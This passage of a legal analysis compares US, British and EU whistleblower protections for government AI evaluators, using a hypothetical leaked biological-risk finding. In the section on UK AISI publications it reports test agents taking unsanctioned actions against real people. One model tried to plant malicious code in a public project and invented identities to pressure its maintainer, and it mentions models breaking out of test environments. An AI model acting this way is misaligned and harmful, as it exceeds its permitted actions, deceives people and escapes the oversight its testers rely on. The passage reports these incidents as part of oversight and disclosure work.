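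The change at the Special Counsel's office soon affected its cases. Early in 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, most of them recent hires. Dellinger persuaded the board to suspend the dismissals of nearly 6,000 at the Agriculture Department. After his removal, the president appointed members of his cabinet to the post on an acting basis, and in April the office told dismissed probationary workers that it would not pursue their complaints. From the spring until October, the board had too few members to decide appeals.

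Career judges still hear cases first, and appeals courts can correct the board. But an evaluator who has embarrassed the White House would need help from a Special Counsel, and perhaps a ruling from board members, all of whom the president can dismiss at will. The Supreme Court's decision in the immigration judges' case suggests that ordinary employees must use the system anyway.

Other measures bypass the board even for employees who have not been reclassified. According to AFGE, which sued in August, a 2026 OPM rule lets OPM declare a current employee "unsuitable", order their removal and hear the appeal itself. Dismissals under Article II also bypass the board. Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge* that Judge Furman, who had let a dismissed prosecutor sue, held in October that such firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law. The Federal Circuit had agreed in June to hear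 another challenge before all its judges, which is rare (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the government wins, an agency could avoid the board without reclassifying anyone.

### Probationary, fixed-term and borrowed staff

CAISSI also takes on people who are not permanent civil servants. When CAISSI was still called CAISI, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest-researcher arrangements as well as federal hiring.

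New employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers them during probation, but they have almost no right to an ordinary appeal, so a retaliation complaint has to start with the Special Counsel. Under a 2025 order, most also lose their jobs when probation ends unless the agency certifies that it wants to keep them. An evaluator can therefore lose the job simply because a manager does nothing. The Act forbids retaliatory inaction, but the evaluator would have to prove that the manager's failure to act was retaliation.

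The courts have been slow to help probationary staff dismissed en masse. In September 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the mass dismissals, but he did not order reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The Supreme Court had already blocked his earlier order to return more than 16,000 people to work. In August 2026, an appeals court heard the government's challenge to the September ruling, but it had not decided the case when AFGE last reported on it.

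The Act also protects fixed-term employees while they are employed. When the term ends, an agency can let them go without charging them with misconduct. The board has allowed employees to challenge a refusal to renew a temporary appointment, but a retaliatory motive is much harder to prove when the job was going to end anyway.

A detailee from another federal agency keeps the rights of their home job. An Energy Department civil servant on loan to CAISSI can therefore use the Act, while an NSA employee must rely on the separate rules for intelligence staff. CAISSI could still send either employee back early.

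Universities and non-profit groups can lend staff too, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. If the agency gives them a temporary federal appointment, they should have the same whistleblower protection as other temporary employees. If they stay on their home employer's payroll, the law treats them as federal employees for a list of purposes that includes the Trade Secrets Act but not the Whistleblower Protection Act. They could then be prosecuted for disclosing a company secret and would lack a civil servant's protection from retaliation. A guest researcher with no federal appointment may have no whistleblower protection unless their employer holds a federal grant or contract.

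### Contractors

A separate law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, including the scientists at Los Alamos, and employees of subcontractors and organisations with federal grants. A similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Both protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or serious misconduct connected with a federal contract. Neither covers work for the intelligence agencies.

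These laws protect disclosures only to certain recipients:

- members and committees of Congress
- inspectors general
- the Government Accountability Office
- federal employees who oversee or manage the contract
- the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies
- courts and grand juries
- people at the contractor whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct

The press and foreign regulators are not on the list, so these laws would not protect a contractor's employee who gave a reporter even version (a), the unclassified summary. A scientist who tells only their project leader, or only a CAISI researcher with no role in managing the contract, may also have told someone who is not on the list. Copying the report to the contractor's compliance office would fix this.

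In other ways contractors' staff are better off than civil servants. At least as worded, the statute does not require the danger they report to involve government misconduct, so the private-company problem from the *Aviles* and *McCarthy* cases should be smaller. They have three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency's head then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy. If the head denies one, or 210 days pass without a decision, the employee can sue the contractor in federal court and ask for a jury. The burdens of proof are the same as for civil servants, and a contractor cannot make its staff sign these rights away.

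The table compares the main groups. Its last column gives the chance that the law protects an evaluator who takes version (a) to the press.

| Evaluator | Who decides a retaliation complaint | Version (a) to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent civil servant | Board, then an appeals court | Uncertain, somewhat better than even |
| Probationary or fixed-term civil servant | The same, but only after a complaint to the Special Counsel | Uncertain, and retaliation is harder to prove |
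| Reclassified civil servant | The agency's own lawyers | Protected on paper at most |
| University or non-profit employee on loan, without a federal appointment | Unclear; possibly the same as for contractors | Probably unprotected |
| Contractor's employee | Agency head after an inspector general's investigation, then a federal court | Unprotected |

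## Katharine Gun, David Shayler and British law

In Britain, an employment tribunal can protect an evaluator or other civil servant who is dismissed for going to the press, but not if the disclosure was a crime. The most important disclosure offences are in the Official Secrets Act 1989. The case of David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, decided whether someone who breaks that Act can use the public interest as a defence.

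### Shayler's conviction and Gun's escape

Shayler left Britain on 23 August 1997, and the next day a newspaper began publishing his articles about MI5, according to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest by criminal defence lawyers. He alleged, among other things, that MI5 had kept files on Labour politicians who had since become ministers. He returned in 2000, and prosecutors charged him with three offences under the Act. Before the trial, the judge ruled that he could not argue that his disclosures were in the public interest. Shayler appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and lost in March 2002. A jury convicted him that November, and he received six months in prison.

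Katharine Gun was a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In early 2003 she learned of an American request for help spying on United Nations delegations, whose votes Washington wanted in support of invading Iraq. She thought the plan broke international law and leaked the request to the *Observer* (Los Angeles Times, *Britain Drops Case Against Translator*). Prosecutors charged her under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, but the case ended on 25 February 2004 when they offered no evidence (Hansard, 2004).

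Gun had planned to argue necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent something much worse. Government lawyers concluded that they could not disprove her claim that she was trying to stop an unlawful war, according to BBC News' *GCHQ decision was 'not political'* (2004). Her lawyers had asked for the advice of the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, on whether the war was legal, so many people suspected that ministers wanted to keep it secret. Goldsmith denied any political motive.

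Gun could raise necessity because Shayler's case had left it open. In a 2001 judgment published by BAILII, the Court of Appeal accepted that necessity might excuse a leak that averted an imminent threat to life, but found nothing in Shayler's case to support that defence. The House of Lords did not decide the point. An evaluator would struggle to use the defence, because a biological attack by an unknown future user of a model is much less imminent than a war that was weeks away. Gun's case set no precedent because it never reached a jury.

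### Why the Lords upheld the Act

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, including for national security. 5RB's *R v Shayler* (2002) explains that the House of Lords had to decide whether the offences in the Official Secrets Act 1989 went further than Article 10 allows. The five judges agreed in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) that the Act left no room for a public-interest defence and that this did not breach Article 10.

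The judges in Shayler's case reasoned that the Official Secrets Act banned only disclosures made "without lawful authority". A former officer worried about wrongdoing could lawfully tell various officials, including the police, the attorney general and ministers. If they did nothing, he could ask the service for permission to tell a wider audience. If the service refused, he could ask a court to review the refusal, and the court would examine it closely. The attorney general also has to consent to most prosecutions under the Act, which the judges saw as a further safeguard. Shayler had used none of these routes before going to a newspaper.

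The judges in *Shayler* had good reason to be cautious, because one officer rarely knows enough to judge what a disclosure will damage, and a jury would reach its verdict only after the damage was done. But their reasoning assumes that officials will consider a request to disclose honestly and that a court can review a refusal in time. If a model were due for release in three weeks, a court probably could not finish its review before then. An evaluator could ask a British court to consider the test for leaks that the European Court of Human Rights has developed since 2002, but *Shayler* binds the lower courts.

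The judges were also describing the routes open to a former officer. Under section 7 of the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, people who have left government service may disclose information to a Crown servant, such as a minister, civil servant or police officer, for the purposes of the recipient's job. A serving civil servant has lawful authority only for disclosures made "in accordance with his official duty". A report to a manager or to an official appointed by the department to hear concerns should easily qualify, but an unauthorised email to another department might not.

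### The Act's two levels

The Act treats intelligence staff much more strictly than other civil servants. Members of MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6 commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence that they hold because of their position. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the disclosure caused harm. The rule also covers "notified" persons, people outside the agencies whom a minister has told in writing that it applies to them. 2 Hare Court (2019), a barristers' chambers, describes this group as "held to the highest standard".

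Other civil servants and government contractors commit an offence only if the information falls into one of four categories and, in most cases, the disclosure is damaging:

| Category | What prosecutors must show |
|---|---|
| Security or intelligence | The disclosure damaged the agencies' work or was likely to |
| Defence | It harmed the armed forces, seriously harmed British interests abroad or endangered British citizens there, or was likely to |
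| International relations | It seriously harmed British interests abroad or endangered British citizens there, or was likely to |
| Crime | It led to an offence or hindered the police, or was likely to; for material from intercepted messages, no harm is needed |

The maximum sentence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 is two years in prison, compared with ten years per count under the American Espionage Act. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information fell into the protected category or that disclosing it would be damaging. The 1989 Act also covers disclosures Crown servants make abroad, so it would still apply if an evaluator disclosed the information in Brussels.

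None of these offences depends on whether a document is marked "secret", although a marking is useful evidence that disclosure would do harm. Version (c) of the test case, the classified finding, therefore has no exact British equivalent. The closest is a finding that belongs to one of the four categories and whose disclosure would do the required damage.

### Which level applies to UK AISI

UK AISI's own staff are civil servants in the science department, so the lower level covers them unless a minister has notified them otherwise. A minister may notify someone if their work is connected with the intelligence agencies and national security requires it. A notice lasts five years and can be renewed. The government has not said how many evaluators have received one. Those most likely to have one work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, or use classified intelligence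 to design tests. The minister must serve the notice on the person, so evaluators can check their records to find out whether they have received one.

Staff on loan from GCHQ or MI5 (secondees) remain members of their home agency, so the higher level probably applies to them. A secondee could argue that a biological result was the institute's work and was unrelated to intelligence. But the Act defines information about security or intelligence to include anything the agencies hold. If UK AISI had sent GCHQ the result, prosecutors could argue that the definition covered it.

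The same definition could cover an ordinary evaluator's finding, but prosecutors would have to show likely damage to the agencies' work. A summary that says a commercial model helps novices with a dangerous task would seldom cause such damage. It would also fall outside "defence", which the Act limits to Britain's own forces, weapons, military planning and wartime supplies.

The other two categories pose bigger risks for evaluators. UK AISI tests models jointly with CAISI, and anything the Americans supplied in confidence counts as information from another state. Under section 3, its confidentiality alone may be enough to show that disclosure was likely to harm British interests abroad. Section 4, on crime, could cover a working jailbreak or a laboratory protocol, because publishing it could lead someone to commit an offence. A warning that leaves out the protocol, as in the test case, should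 fall outside section 4.

### Protection under the Employment Rights Act

In 1998, Parliament added Britain's whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The Act protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to "the health or safety of any individual", and the deliberate concealment of any of these.

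This list suits an AI evaluator better than the American one. The danger can come from anyone and arise anywhere, so the evaluator, unlike the tax examiner Aviles, does not have to show that the government was involved. If managers hid a danger, that would be a second ground for disclosure. The evaluator's case is weakest on the requirement that the danger already exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penta* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely", in the part about legal obligations, as more probable than not. The evaluator would reply that the law requires only that people are likely to be endangered, and that releasing the model endangers them even if an attack remains improbable.

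The conditions become stricter as the audience widens:

- **The employer.** The worker needs only the reasonable beliefs described above. Telling someone outside the organisation under a procedure that the employer has authorised counts as telling the employer.
- **A regulator on an official list.** The worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that regulator's remit. Members of Parliament are on the list too, but only for subjects assigned to another body on it.
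- **The press or anyone else.** The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. Normally they must also have told the employer or a listed regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances.

For an "exceptionally serious" failure, a worker may go to the press without meeting the condition about earlier reports, but the disclosure must still be reasonable. The evaluator in the test case has already reported to managers, so would not need this exception. To decide whether a disclosure is reasonable, a tribunal considers who received it, how serious the problem is, how the employer responded to the earlier report, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence that the employer owed to someone else. UK AISI probably owes such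 a duty to the developers that lend it models.

A disclosure loses protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. The Act also excludes people who work for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and this exclusion probably covers a GCHQ secondee at UK AISI. But contractors' employees, unlike their American counterparts, can go to the press on the same conditions as civil servants. Any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

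An evaluator who wins can receive uncapped compensation. The tribunal can also order reinstatement, but an employer that refuses to comply only has to pay more compensation. Within seven days of dismissal, an evaluator can apply for interim relief, an order that continues their salary until the full hearing. The tribunal grants it only if the claim looks likely to succeed. As in the United States, these remedies would not make the finding public.

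### Josie Stewart and the Civil Service Code

Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, showed that a civil servant can win an employment claim after going to the press. She told the BBC's *Newsnight* about the department's handling of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Foreign Office removed her security clearance and dismissed her in 2022. In February 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unfair and that removing her clearance was unlawful punishment for whistleblowing, according to a briefing for MPs by the whistleblowing charity Protect (2026).

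The ruling in Stewart's case contrasts sharply with *Egan*, which prevents the American civil service board from reviewing the reasons for a clearance decision. But other tribunals do not have to follow Stewart's ruling, which took her about three years to obtain. She also exposed failures in her own department, while an evaluator would be disclosing a result about a company that had trusted the government with its model.

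Stewart went to the BBC because she did not trust her department to investigate and thought she had nowhere to turn outside the civil service. The Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority. Instead, those who see a breach of the Code can tell a manager or a nominated officer, an official outside their line of management who handles such concerns. If they are not satisfied with the answer, they can complain to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of the departments.

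The Code requires officials to base advice on evidence and not to ignore "inconvenient facts". Lowering a figure with no scientific reason, as in version (d), would plainly breach it. Because the Code is part of every civil servant's terms of employment, the change would also count as a breach of a legal obligation under the whistleblower law. Closing a file without giving reasons is a weaker case, since the managers may have considered the result and found it unconvincing.

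The Commission can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot compel a department to warn anyone. Protect complains that the Commission considers only breaches of the Code and often sends cases back to the department. In the 2024 civil service survey, only 51% of staff agreed that it was safe to challenge how their organisation did things. Of the central and local government workers who call Protect's advice line, 67% report being victimised, being dismissed or resigning. People who have had no trouble rarely call, so that figure overstates the risk for whistleblowers in general.

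### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes much more about named American models than CAISI does. Its blog includes reports on the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also publishes some results from versions it tested before release, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) includes such results.

The institute has also disclosed its own failures. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test in which it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer,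 who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, and *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) had reported the institute's account by 6 August.

UK AISI published a second report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October. It examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and draws broader lessons about model behaviour and oversight. The August report had already partly explained the attempt. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned actions.

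These reports name the developers and describe behaviour that embarrassed them, so UK AISI does not treat every unfavourable result as confidential. But the incident involved outsiders, including the software platform GitHub, and the institute had to tell them anyway. The institute discloses less about biology. Since the start of 2025, its blog has listed no report devoted to how much a named model helps novices with dangerous biological work. No law requires the institute to publish, and managers who kept the finding in the test case private would be following its usual practice.

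An evaluator's lawyer could still use this record. If the institute publishes cyber results for named models without losing access to models, it is harder to argue that any unauthorised summary would drive developers away. The institute would answer that it carefully agrees the timing and content of its reports, and that a leak days before a launch is different.

### The Law Commission's proposals

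The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally opposed adding a public-interest defence to the Official Secrets Act in its 2017 consultation paper, *Protection of official data*. After strong criticism from journalists and civil liberties groups, its final report in September 2020 recommended one. A defendant would have to prove that it was in the public interest both for the recipient to have the information and for the defendant to disclose it in the way they did. Canada already has a narrower defence of this kind.

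The Commission also proposed an independent commissioner to whom officials could take concerns they could not lawfully make public. The commissioner would have to act quickly and could compel cooperation. The commissioner would help an evaluator with a classified finding more than the defence would, because a defence helps only after a prosecution has begun. Protect wants a similar outside body for the whole civil service.

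Other proposals were harsher on leakers. The Commission thought the two-year maximum sentence was too low for the worst cases. It also wanted prosecutors to prove what the defendant knew or believed about the risk of damage, instead of the damage itself. Prosecutors would then not need to reveal further secrets in court, but an official could be convicted for a leak that did no harm.

In a 2021 consultation, the government argued that the Act already complied with Article 10 and that the proposed defence and commissioner could undermine efforts to prevent damaging leaks. Parliament replaced the older espionage laws with the National Security Act 2023 but left the 1989 Act's main offences in place. As of April 2026, the 1989 Act still had no public-interest defence.

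### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

A bill now in Parliament, known as the Hillsborough Law, would impose a duty of candour on public officials. It is named after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football fans died and police covered up their mistakes. The House of Commons passed it on 14 July 2026 after a dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence agencies (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The Lords were expected to approve it within weeks, but UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), a page last updated on 26 November, still lists it as a bill.

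Despite its name, the duty would not let evaluators warn the public. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), it applies to dealings with public inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. Officials with relevant information would have to come forward, and those who deliberately obstructed an inquiry by staying silent could face two years in prison. No inquiry exists in the test case, but if someone later used the model in an attack and ministers set up an inquiry, the evaluator would have to come forward.

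Vaz pointed out in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* that the bill also leaves existing secrecy laws intact, including the Official Secrets Act. Intelligence staff would give protected information to the head of their agency, who would normally have to pass it to the inquiry.

A separate clause could matter more for version (d). Officials would commit an offence if they misled the public, intentionally or recklessly, and knew or ought to have known that their act was seriously improper. A manager who published a figure knowing that no data supported it might commit that offence. The evaluator could then report a suspected crime as well as a breach of the Code.

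### The test case in Britain

The table gives the chance that an ordinary UK AISI civil servant would be protected from dismissal, assuming they have already reported the finding internally and no minister has notified them. For version (c), it also assumes that disclosure outside official channels would be damaging under the Official Secrets Act.

| Audience | (a) Summary | (b) With company secrets | (c) Officially secret | (d) Evidence of alteration |
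|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or nominated officer | Strong protection | Strong protection | Strong protection if cleared to see it | Strong protection |
| Civil Service Commission | Probably protected | Probably protected | Only by a secure route that officials approve | Strong protection |
| MP or British regulator | Probably protected | Uncertain | Unprotected | Probably protected |
| Foreign regulator | Uncertain | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain |
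| Press and public | Uncertain, somewhat better than even | Uncertain, worse than even | Unprotected | Probably protected |

Britain has no dedicated regulator of frontier models, so the evaluator may not be able to show that the finding falls within a listed body's remit. Telling an MP or a regulator could still be protected under the stricter conditions for other audiences, and a tribunal would probably find either more reasonable than telling a newspaper. Giving formal evidence to a parliamentary committee is safer than emailing one MP, because parliamentary privilege generally stops courts from using such evidence against the witness, but the committee has to agree to receive it first.

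Version (b) is less dangerous in Britain than in the United States, because Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. The developer could sue for breach of confidence, but British judges recognise a public-interest defence to that claim. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave newspapers internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate machines could lead to wrongful convictions. An evaluator could make a similar argument for disclosing files that contradict a developer's safety claim, but not for disclosing files that only describe how the model works.

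Giving company secrets to a foreign government is much riskier. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who discloses a trade secret without authority, intending to benefit a foreign power, commits a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The Act has no general exception for allies. An evaluator who sent a developer's files to CAISI could argue that they meant to protect the public, but sending only the summary would be safer.

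A GCHQ secondee with the same finding should report it only through internal channels in every version of this scenario. A secondee whom the agency dismissed for disclosing a summary would probably have no whistleblower claim, even if prosecutors could not show that the summary concerned security or intelligence.

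## Paul van Buitenen, Guja v. Moldova and European law

Evaluators at the EU's AI Office work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's own employment law, the Staff Regulations, governs what they may disclose. The EU added most of the regulations' whistleblowing rules in 2004, after Paul van Buitenen, a Commission auditor, had helped bring about the resignation of all 20 commissioners. Evaluators who work for a European government rely instead on national law and, if that fails, on the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court.

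### The auditor's file

In 1998 van Buitenen worked in the Commission's financial control department. He wrote a 34-page document, later obtained by The Independent, alleging that aides and consultants hired by several commissioners had helped defraud the EU budget. In late November he warned the Commission's top civil servant, Carlo Trojan, that he would go public unless the Commission did more, according to a profile on European Sources Online. He also drove a carload of documents to Luxembourg for the Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts.

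Van Buitenen turned to the European Parliament on 9 December, the date he gives for his disclosure in *The European Anti-Fraud Office... Ten Years later* (2009). He handed the file to Magda Aelvoet, a Green member, in what he thought was confidence, but word got out within an hour. The Independent's *Focus* recounts that in January a Green member leaked his name to the press.

The Commission suspended van Buitenen in December 1998 for passing on internal documents. In the same month the Parliament voted against approving the Commission's accounts for 1996, and five independent experts then examined the allegations. The whole Commission resigned in March 1999, as soon as the experts reported. In a resolution reproduced in the CVCE archive, the Parliament noted that the experts had found no commissioner directly and personally involved in fraud. It also asked the Commission to reconsider van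 Buitenen's case.

On 31 March, Reuters (1999) filmed van Buitenen, who was still suspended, asking for his auditor's job back or a transfer to the Parliament or the Court of Auditors. *Brussels whistleblower quits in despair* (2002) reports that he left the Commission in August 2002 and returned to the Netherlands, saying he could see no change in Brussels. Dutch voters elected him to the European Parliament in 2004.

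### What the Staff Regulations allow

Article 17 of the Staff Regulations bars officials from disclosing without authorisation any information they received at work, unless it is already public, and the ban continues after they leave. It has no exception for harmless or unclassified information, so it covers even version (a) of the test case, the short summary of the agency's own result. The same rule binds the Commission's temporary and contract staff, who include many of the AI Office's technical specialists. The Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

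Article 22a requires officials to report in writing, without delay, any facts they learn of that suggest illegal activity harming the EU's interests or a serious breach of duty by someone working for the EU. They can make this internal report to a superior, the Secretary-General or the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF), which the Commission set up in 1999. The Commission may not punish officials for such a report if they acted reasonably and honestly.

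Article 22a does not mention danger to the public, so an official with version (a) should point to a possible breach of the law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, to assess and reduce that risk. A developer that badly understates what its model can do for a novice may be in breach. Version (d), the two drafts, fits Article 22a more easily, because falsifying a finding would be a serious breach of an official's duties.

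OLAF investigates independently but belongs to the Commission. Ten years after his disclosure, van Buitenen cited experts who had found that OLAF's supervisory committee lacked the legal basis for real supervision. An official who distrusts both the managers and OLAF can turn to the European Ombudsman or to the presidents of the Commission, the Parliament, the Council or the Court of Auditors. Article 22b protects these disclosures if the official reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, and has first told OLAF or the Commission and given them time to act.

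The body that receives the report decides how long it needs, and has up to 60 days to tell the official how long that is. The official does not have to wait if the period is unreasonable in the circumstances, and a release date a few weeks away is a good reason to consider it unreasonable. If van Buitenen acted today, Article 22b would probably protect an approach to the president of the Court of Auditors, but it would not protect giving the file to Aelvoet, who was an ordinary member of the Parliament.

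Under Article 17a, an official who wants to publish an article about the EU's work must notify the Commission in advance. The Commission then has 30 working days to object, and may do so only if it can show that publication could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in that time, it is treated as having no objection. But the ban in Article 17 still applies, so the Commission's silence does not authorise the official to reveal an unpublished test result. The wait of about six weeks is also too long for the test case.

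Until 2004, officials had to get permission to publish, not just give notice. Bernard Connolly, a Commission economist, published a book attacking European monetary union in 1995 without permission. The Commission dismissed him, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2001.

Article 22c requires each EU institution to have a confidential procedure for complaints of retaliation. An official normally complains to the institution first. The institution has four months to answer, and the official can then sue in the EU's General Court, which can annul a dismissal.

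### The AI Act's confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The article also protects investigations, public security and classified information.

Article 78's protection for company secrets has an exception that the American Trade Secrets Act lacks. It excludes cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. An official who disclosed version (b), the result with the developer's files, could invoke this exception. But Article 17 of the Staff Regulations would still forbid the disclosure, and so might the separate protection for investigations. The exception therefore helps more against a claim by the developer than against discipline by the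 Commission.

Article 78 also leaves the Commission free to issue warnings and to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality agreements. The Commission could lawfully send the finding to UK AISI under such an agreement, but an official acting alone could not. An AI Office manager has less reason to keep findings secret than a manager at CAISI or UK AISI, because a developer that objects to a leak cannot simply refuse the AI Office further access.

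### The scientific panel's alert

The AI Act gives independent scientists a formal way to warn the AI Office, a power that some proposals would copy elsewhere. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*), or if a model appears to meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

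The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. At least half the panel's members plus one, or 31 of a full panel, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to close it or to act, for example by demanding information or evaluating the model. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can restart the wait by asking for more information. The Commission can eventually ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

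No alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of test environments. It does not mention an alert. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. The rules do not expressly require anyone to publish an alert, so the panel could have sent one privately.

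An AI Office official cannot issue an alert and has no general right to pass a confidential finding to a panel member. The procedure is more useful to panel members, because the Commission can appoint them to evaluate models and they can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. A member who found the danger in the test case would still need to persuade at least 30 colleagues. That could be hard, since only the rapporteur (the member leading a task) and two contributors may see company documents that the Commission obtains at the panel's request.

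The alert would also go back to the office whose managers had closed the file, but they would at least have to record a decision. If they ignored the alert and the panel member told the press, the Commission could dismiss the member for breaking the declaration of confidentiality that all members sign.

### The Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Member states had to pass laws implementing the directive by 17 December 2021, after Britain had left the EU. The European Court of Human Rights quotes the directive's main provisions in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work in the public or private sector, including civil servants, the self-employed, trainees, former workers and contractors' staff.

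The Directive would therefore cover an evaluator at a French or German government agency, and an employee of a private firm that the AI Office hired to test a model. It may not cover an AI Office official, even though it mentions "civil servants", because the Staff Regulations, not national employment law, govern how the Commission treats its officials. The firm's employee could then have more freedom to speak than the official who commissioned the test.

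The evaluator needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and shows a breach of one of the EU laws the Directive covers. Motive does not matter. The evaluator may report internally or go straight to an outside authority designated by the member state. The Directive also protects going to the press if the evaluator has already reported to such an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. The evaluator can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because of a risk of irreversible damage.

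That exception suits the test case, since the model will be on the market within weeks and nobody can recall a biological protocol once a user has it. Showing a breach is harder, because the AI Act exempts research and a developer may not yet have broken it if the model is still unreleased. As Stanciuc noted, legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during testing. But the Directive's preamble extends protection to breaches that are "very likely" to happen, and releasing the model without dealing with the danger could be one.

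The Directive leaves national and EU law on classified information unchanged, so it gives an evaluator no right to disclose version (c), the classified finding, however serious the danger. But an evaluator who discloses company secrets is not liable if they reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to reveal a breach and the disclosure meets the Directive's other conditions. Disclosing a complete copy of the developer's files would seldom be necessary if a summary would reveal the breach.

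### How Strasbourg judges a leak

The Strasbourg court judges leaks under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the article Shayler relied on. It set out its test for whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). In 2003, Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters. One showed the deputy speaker of parliament asking the Prosecutor General to step in on behalf of four police officers under investigation. The office dismissed Guja. The court weighed six criteria and held that the dismissal had breached Article 10. Moldova reinstated him but soon dismissed him again, and in 2018 the court held that the second dismissal was also a breach.

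In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the court applied the same test to an intelligence officer. Constantin Bucur monitored telephone taps for the Romanian Intelligence Service and noticed signs that many, including taps on journalists and politicians, were illegal. His superior rebuked him for raising the matter. A member of the parliamentary committee overseeing the service advised him to hold a press conference, and he did so in May 1996, with recordings marked top secret. A military court gave him a suspended prison sentence of two years.

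The Strasbourg court ruled for Bucur because he had no effective official channel for his concerns, and because the public interest in learning about illegal surveillance outweighed the harm to the service. It also criticised the Romanian courts for not examining whether the information deserved its classification, a question the American courts described earlier rarely examine. But Bucur had exposed illegal acts by the state, while the evaluator's finding mainly concerns a private product. A government could also more easily justify keeping a biological danger secret than an illegal wiretap.

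The court revised the test in *Halet v. Luxembourg*. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 confidential documents about its clients' taxes as part of the LuxLeaks disclosures. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In 2021 a panel of Strasbourg judges found no breach. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest bench, reversed that decision by twelve votes to five, according to Voorhoof (2023) in *Case law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg LuxLeaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*.

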